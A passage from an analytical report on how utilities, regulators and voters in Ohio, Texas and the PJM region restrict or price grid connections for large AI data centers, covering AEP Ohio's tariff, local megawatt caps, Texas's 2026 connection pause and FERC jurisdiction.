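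State Engineer Teresa Wilhelmsen has to decide on legal grounds, not on the number of protesters. She can consider how much water is available, the effect on other water rights, whether the project is feasible and whether the company can pay for it. She can also consider harm to the public welfare, which gives her more discretion than Arizona's officials had over Beale's wells. The most important evidence will probably be how much water the ranch has actually consumed. If it consumed less than 987 acre-feet in a typical year, the change would take more water from the lake. Her decision could take up to 18 months, and either side could then go to court.

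Refusing this right would not necessarily end the project, because the developers had about 10,000 acre-feet of water under contract elsewhere and could redesign the power plant to use less. The refusal of water to the 862-acre campus in Hood County, Texas, came closer to ending a project by itself, though the developer went to court to save it.

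## Ohio: a utility's connection terms and voters' megawatt caps

AEP Ohio, the electric utility that serves Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. State regulators ended the freeze in July 2025, and data centers could then connect if they committed to years of minimum payments. In November 2026, voters in 18 Ohio municipalities approved 21 measures to restrict large data centers. The developer of a gigawatt campus can afford the minimum payments, but the campus would exceed the 25 MW cap that many such measures contain.

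### Why AEP Ohio stopped accepting data centers

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) explained the freeze in its order of 9 July 2025, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case. Central Ohio no longer has any power plants under the control of PJM, the regional grid operator, so it imports its electricity over 765-kilovolt lines. Peak demand there was about 4,000 MW in 2023, of which data centers used 600 MW. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts to supply another 4,400 MW by 2030, including 4,000 MW for data centers. More than 50 customers had asked for over 30,000 MW more at about 90 sites.

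The company's planners studied what would happen if load rose above 10,000 MW. Another 1,500 MW would overload equipment and cause voltage problems across the region, and might require a new extra-high-voltage line. Another 4,500 MW would require three new 765-kilovolt lines. If AEP Ohio built those lines and the data centers never came, its other customers would have to pay for them.

AEP Ohio therefore queued new requests and stopped signing agreements with data centers in the area. It kept its existing commitments and continued to accept other kinds of customers. The company told prospective data center customers about the freeze, but Google complained that AEP Ohio did not notify the commission for more than a year. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the utility imposed the freeze for 28 months without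 first getting the commission's approval.

Campaigners against data centers see the freeze as a precedent, and the AI Now Institute lists it as a strong example of a statewide or regional moratorium. But a utility imposed it to protect its network, and about 4,000 MW of data center load already under contract could go ahead. Developers could also look for sites outside central Ohio.

### What the commission ordered

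In May 2024 AEP Ohio applied for a large-load tariff that would apply only to data centers. Two groups of parties then proposed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others wanted the tariff to cover any new customer above 50 MW, whatever its business, and only where AEP Ohio could prove that transmission capacity was short. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, a state office that represents households, wanted stricter terms for data centers alone. The Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the technology companies' proposal would have moved more costs onto residential bills.

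The commission voted 5–0 to adopt the stricter settlement with one change (PUCO, 2025). The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW and existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. It exempts customers who had already signed agreements, unless they expand by more than 25 MW.

As under DTE's contracts in Michigan, each customer pays for a minimum share of its contracted capacity. For a contract above 75 MW, the minimum is the contracted capacity less 17.5 MW or 85 percent of that capacity, whichever is lower. Above about 117 MW the 85 percent figure is lower, so it applies to any frontier training cluster. If 85 percent of the customer's highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months is higher than this minimum, the customer pays for that amount instead. AEP Ohio's earlier tariff set the minimum at 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

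The contract covers a ramp-up period of up to four years, followed by eight more years. During the ramp-up, contracted capacity must reach at least 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of the final figure in successive years. The table applies these terms to a 1,000 MW campus, using an illustrative demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month. It excludes the cost of the electricity itself.

| Year of service | Contracted capacity | Minimum billed demand | Minimum charge per year |
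|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $51 million |
| 2 | 650 MW | 552.5 MW | $66 million |
| 3 | 800 MW | 680 MW | $82 million |
| 4 | 900 MW | 765 MW | $92 million |
| 5 to 12 | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | $102 million |

The minimum comes to about $1.1 billion over 12 years. If the campus used only 600 MW once complete, it would still pay demand charges on 850 MW. If it used 900 MW, it would pay for 900 MW. AEP Ohio told the commission that data centers often use more than 95 percent of their maximum possible consumption, so a busy training campus would rarely pay more because of the minimum.

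A customer can leave five years after the ramp-up ends, which for this campus is the end of year nine. The exit fee is at least three years of minimum charges, or about $306 million. Only three years of the contract would remain by then, so leaving early would save the company nothing on its minimum bill.

Customers with a credit rating below A- from S&P or A3 from Moody's must also provide a guarantee from a parent company or post collateral equal to half their minimum charges, or about $550 million here. The commission's one change lets a financial sponsor meet this requirement if it also signs the contract. The largest technology companies have high enough ratings to avoid posting collateral, so the rule mainly affects independent developers and younger AI companies.

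Even the full $1.1 billion is about 3 percent of Epoch AI's $35.8 billion estimate for Colossus 2. A company that expects to fill its campus has little reason to abandon it over these terms, but the same commitment could ruin a developer that has an option on farmland and no tenant.

### How much of the queue was real

Once the freeze ended, developers who wanted to stay in the queue had to show that they owned, leased or had an option on their sites, and they had 45 days to pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for an engineering study. They requested studies for 13,022.7 MW at 36 sites. AEP Ohio then offered them contracts, and by February 2026 they had signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. That was 81 percent less than the 30,000 MW originally in the queue. AEP (2025) gave PJM a higher starting figure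 of 38,000 MW, which would make the drop 85 percent.

*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Marietta Times, 2026) reports the utility's claim that the tariff filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects. That explanation is convincing for the first 17,000 MW, because nobody with a site and a tenant for a project worth billions would give up a place in the queue to save $100,000. Some requests may also have been duplicates, since a developer can ask for power at several sites and build at only one.

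The second fall, of about 7,400 MW, is harder to interpret. These developers had paid for studies, but they withdrew or missed a deadline when AEP Ohio presented its service plans and financial terms. Some may have had real projects but lacked the money for collateral or found the connection date too late. Developers signed for 49 percent of the load they had asked AEP Ohio to study in central Ohio, but only 25 percent elsewhere. If late connections were the main cause, central Ohio should have lost the largest share, because transmission capacity was scarcest there. The difference suggests that weak projects accounted for much of the second fall as well, although confirming this would require AEP Ohio to disclose who withdrew and why.

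Manufacturers had accused the company of inflating its forecasts. On 9 February 2026, Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* summarized their claim that even the reduced forecast of 13 GW included at least 3.3 GW of "paper demand", which raises the price of generating capacity for everyone. AEP Ohio reported the 5,642 MW three days later, so the manufacturers' estimate of the excess was, if anything, too low.

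The freeze may still have been necessary even though the queue was exaggerated. The commission found that the network could not reliably serve anything beyond the 4,400 MW already under contract, and the new agreements add 4,842 MW in central Ohio alone. Together they exceed half of AEP Ohio's recent statewide peak, which WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* puts at between 8,000 and 10,500 MW. The tariff removed most of the requests on paper but left enough contracted load for five one-gigawatt campuses.

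### The duty to serve and the ban on undue discrimination

Ohio law requires an electric utility to meet the reasonable needs of customers in its territory and to provide adequate service on just and reasonable terms. Google and several other parties argued that the freeze broke this duty, because AEP Ohio had a legal monopoly over the area and was turning customers away. AEP Ohio answered that the duty extends only to what is reasonable, and that connecting everyone would have risked blackouts for its existing customers, whom it also had a duty to serve.

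The commission accepted the freeze as a temporary measure while it considered the tariff, then ordered AEP Ohio to end the freeze and process the queue as soon as the tariff took effect. The decision supports a pause while regulators work out terms, but not a permanent refusal of customers who are willing to pay for the lines they need.

A price condition fits the duty to serve much better, because the customer still gets its power. But the price must have some relation to cost or risk. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, relied on an expert who calculated that the minimum charges were far higher than needed to cover the new lines. The coalition said this was the only quantitative analysis of the question in the case. The commission still sided with AEP Ohio, mainly because the company could not know how much of the load would arrive. That reasoning would not support tripling the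 minimum merely to keep data centers away.

Ohio also forbids a utility to charge customers differently for the same service under substantially the same conditions. The technology companies said the new tariff did this, because a factory and a data center that each draw 100 MW need the same wires. They cited a 1979 case, *Mahoning County Townships v. Public Utilities Commission*, in which the Ohio Supreme Court required "actual and measurable differences" in how the utility serves the two groups. The commission relied instead on a 1994 decision, *Allnet Communications v. Public Utilities Commission*, under which different treatment is unlawful only if it lacks a reasonable basis.

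It found several such reasons. Data centers accounted for nearly all the growth, and because they run day and night, they cannot easily move their demand away from peak hours. They also depend on one industry, so a fall in demand for AI, or much more efficient chips, could leave many of them underused at once. A utility that serves a mixture of factories can expect some to grow as others shrink.

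The opponents' best evidence came from AEP Ohio's sister companies, which had agreed to terms in Indiana and West Virginia that apply to all very large customers. AEP Ohio replied that an Indiana utility owns power plants and can sell surplus electricity if a customer never shows up, while an Ohio utility with an unused transmission line has nothing to sell. That explains why the risk is greater in Ohio, but not why a large factory should be exempt from the tariff. The argument about a single industry is stronger on that point.

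Opponents have taken the dispute to the Ohio Supreme Court, which can reverse a commission order if it is unlawful or unreasonable. The Buckeye Institute wants the court to strike down the tariff. If it does, AEP Ohio could probably still apply similar terms to every customer above a certain size, as its sister companies do. A tariff for frontier training alone would be much harder to defend. AEP Ohio would need evidence that a training cluster costs more to serve, or is more likely to leave, than a data center of the same size that runs models for users.

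### The November 2026 votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored restrictions in 40 of them, by the National Law Review's count. Ohio had 21 of the 41. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures nationwide began as citizens' petitions.

Other reports give different totals, mostly because they appeared earlier. The New Republic reported at least 33 restrictions, including at least six outright bans, and Mahoney wrote of "nearly 40" measures the day after the vote. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count of 44 successful restrictions by the consulting firm Rosebud. Rosebud must have included some votes that the others left out, but its figure for Ohio is also 21. Harwood, North Dakota, is the only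 exception that any of the counts mention.

The 40 results also include measures other than new bans. Some require residents' consent for large projects, impose short moratoriums or change the terms of tax incentives. In one place, voters restricted data centers by refusing to open public land to them. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW.

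In Grove City, southwest of Columbus, a developer called Headwaters asked the city to annex 310 acres for a campus of at least six data center buildings. The city council adopted a one-year moratorium in June, but residents wanted a permanent restriction and drafted a charter amendment. It covers "Heavy Industrial Development", meaning any project that occupies at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 MW at peak or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026).

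The organizers deliberately mentioned data centers only once in the amendment, as an example. This may help in court, since a company cannot easily claim that a rule about all large industrial projects singles out its industry. The site is still outside the city, so Headwaters could try to build there without annexation. Township rules would then apply, and two nearby townships have their own moratoriums.

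### A megawatt cap compared with a minimum bill

A 1,000 MW campus is 40 times the size a 25 MW cap would allow. Under the assumptions above, its owner can meet AEP Ohio's terms by paying about $1.1 billion over 12 years, but no payment would satisfy the cap. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and infrastructure for its data centers. Companies that make such promises have accepted the principle behind the tariff, so a stricter one might not deter them.

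The cap could also affect a campus with its own gas turbines. AEP Ohio's tariff applies to the capacity a customer contracts for from the grid, and a campus with enough on-site power needs little or none. A cap on a building's total demand would cover both grid and on-site power if the ordinance says so. A local cap also needs a rule like the tariff's, which adds together the loads of companies under common ownership. Otherwise, a developer could divide one campus among several companies, each with 25 MW.

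Critics quoted by the National Law Review say that the usual thresholds are hard to measure and have no clear technical basis. The 25 MW figure is rough. Barry Blankenship, who campaigns for a statewide cap, defended it as the only size needed for phones, laptops and Facebook, according to WHIO's *Ohio Attorney General certifies ‘Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center’ proposal* (2026). But large internet companies already use much bigger buildings for ordinary services. The exact number makes little difference to a frontier campus, which even a 100 MW cap would exclude.

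The caps' weakness is that each applies only within one city, while AEP Ohio's tariff applies throughout its service territory. Ohio has more than 200 data center projects planned or under construction, and Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition says developers are already moving from central Ohio to other parts of the state.

The campuses that the caps don't affect include Meta's Prometheus project in New Albany, northeast of Columbus, a cluster of about a gigawatt for developing the company's AI models. New Albany voters could at most use a 25 MW limit to prevent later expansion, and vested rights may protect even partly built halls. The National Law Review notes that the caps may even raise the value of campuses that already have permits and power by making new sites scarcer.

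The two tools can reinforce each other. A developer that signs up for power with AEP Ohio must reimburse all of the utility's construction costs if it cancels before the connection is ready or delays by more than 12 months. If voters then adopt a cap, or a council adopts a pause of more than a year, the developer could owe AEP Ohio for a line to a site where nothing has been built. Developers therefore have a strong reason to secure their land-use approvals before they sign.

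### What Ohio voters can decide by petition

The Ohio Constitution lets residents of a city or village propose laws on any matter the municipality can legislate on. They can also petition to amend a city's charter, and ten of the 21 measures in November were charter amendments. A city council can repeal an ordinary ordinance but can't change the charter without the voters' approval. Township residents can demand a referendum on a rezoning, but they have no general power to propose laws.

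Voters can also reserve the final decision on a project for themselves. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), a developer wanted to build apartments in an Ohio city whose charter required 55 percent of voters to approve any change in land use. The US Supreme Court held that this requirement did not violate due process. The decision helps cities that adopt consent requirements for data centers.

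As in Kansas, these powers do not cover administrative decisions. In *Buckeye Community Hope Foundation v. Cuyahoga Falls* (1998), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a city's approval of a site plan, because the council was only applying existing zoning rules to one project. Residents can change the rules for future data centers or challenge a rezoning, but they usually cannot vote down a plan that complies with current rules.

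After Amazon proposed a $4 billion data center in Wilmington, in southwest Ohio, residents gathered enough signatures within a week and a half for an ordinance on noise, setbacks, wastewater and the removal of abandoned buildings. One clause would also have let people sue data centers over zoning violations. On 18 September the Ohio Supreme Court kept the whole ordinance off the ballot because a city cannot create such a right to sue, as WYSO's *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026) reports.

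The petition included a clause to remove any unlawful part and keep the rest, but the majority did not address it. Justice Patrick Fischer, the only dissenter, argued that courts rather than election officials should judge whether a proposal is lawful, and should do so after voters have adopted it. His approach would have let Wilmington vote on the noise and setback rules. Under the majority's approach, one unlawful clause can make a campaign miss an election, and the Wilmington residents have to collect their signatures again.

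A measure that voters approve can still be challenged later. In Ohio, a general state law overrides a local regulation that conflicts with it. A developer could argue that a 25 MW cap interferes with the utility's duty to serve. The city would answer that the duty applies to buildings that may lawfully exist, and that zoning decides which ones may. The city probably has the better argument, because the state utilities commission does not regulate land use. The state legislature could weaken that argument by expressly limiting local caps.

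Neither the National Law Review's survey nor WVXU's post-election reporting mentions a lawsuit against any of the Ohio measures. It was still early, as election boards had until 24 November to certify the results.

### The proposed statewide ban

The Conserve Ohio campaign wants to put a 25 MW limit on data centers into the state constitution. The attorney general approved the petition in March 2026, and the Ohio Ballot Board unanimously let it proceed as a single measure in April, according to WVXU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). Volunteers had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties. They missed the July deadline and are now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

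High turnout in November made the campaign's task harder. It needs valid signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, a number that will probably rise above 459,000. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that organizer Austin Baurichter estimated the campaign had about 150,000 signatures. Because many signatures turn out to be invalid, the campaign expected in the spring to need close to 700,000 to be sure of 413,000 valid ones, according to WVXU's *Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio can move* (2026). At that rate it would now need nearly 780,000, about five times what it has.

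If the amendment reaches the ballot, it could pass. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 57 percent of adults supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps on the largest data centers. That support could shrink, because business groups and construction unions are likely to campaign against the measure. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation credits data centers with more than $1 billion in state and local taxes in 2024, although only $260 million of that came directly from the industry.

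An amendment would avoid most of the state-law problems that local caps face. It would override the utility's duty to serve and any statute that limited local control, and developers could not escape it by moving to the next township. Developers could still bring federal claims, such as one for a regulatory taking.

Governor-elect Amy Acton may act sooner. She campaigned on a "conditional" moratorium on new construction, which Baurichter dismissed as "political doublespeak" because it would leave Ohio open to some projects. He said his group would accept no less than a full 12-month pause.

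## Texas: the 2026 pause on grid connections

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators not to approve any more data center connections until they had audited the projects waiting to connect. The pause covered the grid that serves most of Texas, a much larger area than AEP Ohio's freeze, which had applied to only part of one utility's territory. Large customers had requested connections totaling about 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. The state had not finished the audit by early December, when OpenAI's Abilene campus was probably already complete.

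### A grid under state control

FERC does not set ERCOT's connection rules or transmission charges because ERCOT's grid barely connects with those of other states. In June 2026 FERC told most grid operators to write new rules for large customers, according to Utility Dive, but Texas was already writing its own.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT and regulates the companies that own the power lines. Texas can therefore decide how a gigawatt campus joins the grid without waiting for a federal agency.

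### Senate Bill 6 and the rules under it

The Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to control how very large customers connect to the grid. The law applies above a threshold set by the state utility commission, normally 75 MW, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide to the law. An applicant must pay the utility at least $100,000 for an initial study and prove control of the site, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The applicant must also disclose any similar project it is considering elsewhere in Texas that might replace this one, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. This disclosure lets planners avoid counting the same campus more than once.

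The law also lets ERCOT order large customers to switch to their backup generators or use less power in an emergency. If the shortage forces utilities to black out some customers, they can include data centers that connected directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025. A few hours without power would delay a training run but not ruin it, because operators regularly save its progress.

Senate Bill 6 also covers data centers that take power directly from an existing plant, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) has adopted a rule for these arrangements. Amazon wants half the output of a Texas nuclear plant, and the commission has until 12 December to decide. ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend approval with a 30-minute emergency cutoff, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*.

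In June 2026, the commission approved a new process for ordinary grid connections. ERCOT would study requests of 75 MW or more in groups, and RCM Hill was anxious to join the first, Batch Zero. Most applicants had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). At that rate, RCM Hill's 1,235 MW campus required a deposit of $61.75 million, which its investors had hesitated to fund.

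The commission adopted its final connection standards in September. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission had dropped a nonrefundable fee from its March draft and given developers longer to start drawing power. Cheaper terms make it easier to keep a doubtful project in the queue. But an earlier draft would have returned only 20 percent of a withdrawing developer's remaining security, which would also have given developers a reason to keep projects they had lost confidence in.

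### Why the queue overstates demand

Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects are seeking connections. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) attributes about 90 percent of the new requests, or roughly 427 GW, to data centers. By comparison, ERCOT's record demand, set on 22 July, is 91 GW.

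Nobody is likely to build all 427 GW. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Colossus 2 works out to about $38 million per megawatt of computing. At that rate, even after subtracting the power used for cooling, the total would be more than $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output.

Requesting a grid connection is cheap enough that a developer with no tenant can apply in several places and wait to see which utility offers the earliest date. The minimum study fee for a 1 GW campus is $100,000, or $100 per megawatt. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, had also said in April that the forecast exceeded the growth he expected.

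Senate Bill 6 should remove some of these requests, but the state still has to decide how much money a developer must put up to show that it is serious. "What demonstrates significant commitment?" energy consultant Doug Lewin asked in Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

AEP Ohio's queue shrank by 81 percent when developers had to commit money. If the same share of data center requests in Texas disappeared, about 80 GW would remain, nearly as much as ERCOT's record demand. This is a rough estimate because the two queues may differ, but it suggests that Texas could be short of power and lines even if four-fifths of the requested load is never built.

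### What Abbott ordered, and by what authority

In a letter to Gleeson and Vegas, Abbott required an audit "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward", according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The audit covers each project's tax breaks, power and water use, cooling system, ownership and effects on neighbors.

The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients that the pause was not a moratorium on development, but Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned that it would disrupt projects already under construction. ERCOT's response supported Morrison Foerster's view. According to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*, ERCOT stopped sorting and studying Batch Zero projects and said it would not let data centers or cryptocurrency miners begin drawing grid power until it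 had verified them.

The governor's press release cites no statute that allows a governor to halt connections. The powers of ERCOT and the commission provide a stronger legal basis for the pause. ERCOT's planning rules already let it require developers to prove their claims about their sites. It had planned to check those claims while its engineers carried out the studies, but Abbott's letter required it to check them first. ERCOT therefore missed a 7 August deadline for classifying projects, and it asked the commission to excuse the delay under a rule that allows exceptions for good cause.

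The questions about noise, water and tax breaks have a weaker legal basis. Regulators conceded at a House committee hearing on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over these matters, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). ERCOT can remove a project from Batch Zero because its developer lied about controlling the land, but removing one over noise would be much harder to defend. Weber's *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (2026) reported that the agencies had already asked lawmakers for more power over data centers in July.

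A developer challenging the pause would have less leverage than RCM Hill had over Hill County. In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT shares the state's sovereign immunity, which generally protects it from suits for damages, and that the commission has exclusive jurisdiction over complaints about ERCOT's conduct as grid operator. The developer would therefore have to complain first to the commission, which was carrying out the governor's request.

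### Sites outside the pause, and the second freeze

The August directive left two large gaps. About 50 Texas counties, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, are outside ERCOT. Data centers that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT may also be exempt, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT applied the community questions only to data centers of 25 MW or more, but that threshold still covered about 8.8 GW of projects too small for Batch Zero.

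On 21 September Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air permits, to halt data center permits until ERCOT finished its audit. A campus with its own gas turbines can operate without an ERCOT grid connection, but it still needs an air permit, so this second order could affect projects anywhere in the state.

The environmental agency applied the order loosely. It kept issuing some permits, according to a public-radio report described in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker found that within days the agency had given preliminary approval to three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits, which could be true if none of the three approvals was final.

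The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's order and more than three weeks before ERCOT's reports were due. Kern cites a Politico report that SpaceX appears to have received the first data center permit after the freeze, for a $24 billion project at Starbase in South Texas.

### The audit so far

ERCOT surveyed more than 400 data center projects (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). The survey had more than 250 questions, and 95 percent of projects had responded by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings to the utility commission a week later.

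The public will see much less than the regulators. ERCOT will publish combined results, but it needs each developer's permission to release individual answers, and the developers of only six projects had indicated they would agree. Some developers worried about revealing their exact locations, so ERCOT offered to name only the county.

The pause was probably hardest on projects that were almost ready to connect. In August, six large customers were due for a quarterly check of whether the grid would remain stable when they started up, and another 17 might have qualified for the November check. ERCOT asked to continue these checks during the audit, but passing one would not authorize a customer to draw power.

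Projects at an earlier stage may lose less time. ERCOT must deliver the Batch Zero study results by 9 April 2027, and its August filing did not ask to move that date. ERCOT does not expect a final transmission plan for the batch until fall 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Many of these campuses would therefore have had to wait for new lines even without the pause.

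### Abilene and other frontier sites

Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of Abilene's eight buildings were finished and delivered. Epoch AI calculates that these six have 618 MW of computing capacity and estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, which Oracle has not confirmed. If all eight buildings have the same capacity, the full campus would have 824 MW, the figure Epoch AI gives in its ranking of the largest sites.

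If those dates are right, OpenAI gained about 206 MW at Abilene during the pause. The campus started with on-site gas power, so it could have run the last buildings without a new grid connection. ERCOT might also have authorized the power before August.

Microsoft will lease a neighboring 700 MW site, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). A lease is a firmer sign of demand than a place in the queue, but it does not guarantee grid power.

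| Capacity | Status | Likely effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first six buildings: 618 MW | Delivered by September | None |
| Abilene, last two buildings: about 206 MW | Probably operating since November | No visible delay |
| Microsoft site beside Abilene: 700 MW | Lease planned | Depends on its power source and existing approvals |
| RCM Hill's campus: 1,235 MW | Proposed, with no known tenant | Study on hold if it kept its place in Batch Zero |

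If Abilene's owners have requested more grid power, that request would belong in a separate row, but ERCOT keeps such details confidential unless the developer agrees to release them. A pause on connections could stop the campus from growing without affecting the computers already there.

Michael Webber, an energy specialist formerly at the University of Texas at Austin, expects projects already under development or construction to continue, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). A pause would have a larger effect if it lasted long enough to block the next group of campuses. Goldman Sachs estimates that Texas has about a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity.

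### What the next governor can do alone

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott on 3 November and takes office on 19 January 2027. FOX 2 Detroit reported that she had called for an immediate moratorium, and *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) confirmed that she pledged one during the campaign. In an October video, she promised to halt all data center approvals until the Legislature passed laws to protect Texans (Infobae, *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos*, 2026). That freeze would cover environmental permits as well as grid connections.

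In July Gina Hinojosa had argued, in her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), that Abbott could impose a moratorium himself through an emergency executive order. John Hall, who runs the Houston Advanced Research Center, also thinks extending the existing pause is largely within a governor's authority.

Hinojosa's difficulty is that Abbott's August pause depended on the agencies' cooperation. Sandra Haverlah of the Texas Consumer Association told KUT News that they had complied partly because Abbott had appointed their leaders. Members of both commissions serve six-year terms, and Hinojosa may have to wait until September 2027 to make her first appointment to the environmental commission. The Texas Constitution lets governors remove only their own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. She can choose which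 utility commissioner serves as chair, but the chair has only one vote.

An emergency order would carry more legal force, because a governor's orders have the force of law during a disaster declared under the Texas Disaster Act. Disasters under the act include droughts and energy emergencies. A declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can renew it. Developers would probably argue that requests for future power are not an emergency, since the commission's chair expects many of those requests to disappear. Hinojosa would have a better case during an actual drought or power shortage, especially if the order covered only data centers that would make it worse.

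Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Ending the industry's tax breaks and giving communities more control would require the Legislature to act, and Democrats will hold the House while Republicans hold the Senate.

Lawmakers may agree on some of this. State Senator Charles Perry's Senate Bill 338 would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax abatements from September 2027. With 15 joint authors, it already has majority support in the Senate. The regular session lasts 140 days, so Hinojosa could have a law to sign by early summer. If the two chambers fail to agree, she would have to call a special session or decide how long to keep renewing a temporary pause, because the next regular session is not until 2029.

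## PJM: who decides which large users are connected or cut off

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. These states share authority over the grid with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), while Texas mostly controls its own. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to some new data centers before other customers during a shortage, partly because that choice belongs to the states. A state commission can therefore decide that data centers lose power first, but its authority to refuse them a connection is much less certain.

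Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana and Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio are both in PJM's territory. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM planned a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the gap, but FERC suspended it until 28 February 2027, mainly over how to divide the cost.

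### The boundary in the Federal Power Act

The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states and gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to buyers who resell the power). FERC must ensure that transmission rates, and practices that directly affect those rates, are just and reasonable and do not unduly discriminate between customers.

A data center's electricity usually falls under both federal and state rules. Its supplier buys power wholesale under FERC's rules and pays a FERC-approved rate to move it over PJM's lines. The supplier then sells the power to the data center at retail under state law. The supplier is normally the transmission customer, so the data center may have no direct dealings with FERC.

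Some states, including Ohio and Pennsylvania, separate the sale of power from its delivery so that customers can choose a supplier. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Supreme Court held that FERC can regulate this separate ("unbundled") transmission service even for retail customers. The Court also allowed FERC to decline to regulate transmission that utilities sell to retail customers together with power.

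The physical connection is harder to classify. A house connects to a low-voltage distribution line, which the state regulates, but a gigawatt campus usually connects directly to the transmission system. FERC controls the terms of that connection if it is part of transmission service, while the state controls them if it is part of serving a retail customer. FERC already regulates how power plants and wholesale buyers connect, but it has never asserted authority over the connection of retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

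### The Energy Department's proposal

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to adopt standard procedures and agreements for connecting large loads anywhere on the interstate transmission system. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules that FERC must consider. The department claimed that these connections fall "squarely" within FERC's jurisdiction, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. State regulators objected, and the proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments.

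FERC has twice avoided saying directly who decides which large users are connected. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clearer rules for co-located data centers, which connect on the power plant's side of its link to the grid. Akin Gump notes that FERC said it did not need to decide in that case whether it could regulate the connection of retail customers.

In March 2026 FERC rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which wanted FERC to establish that PJM may turn away large loads it cannot serve reliably. FERC said it was already considering these issues in other proceedings, according to RTO Insider. PJM therefore still had no clear power to refuse a data center, even though it is responsible for keeping the regional grid stable.

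### The six orders of June 2026

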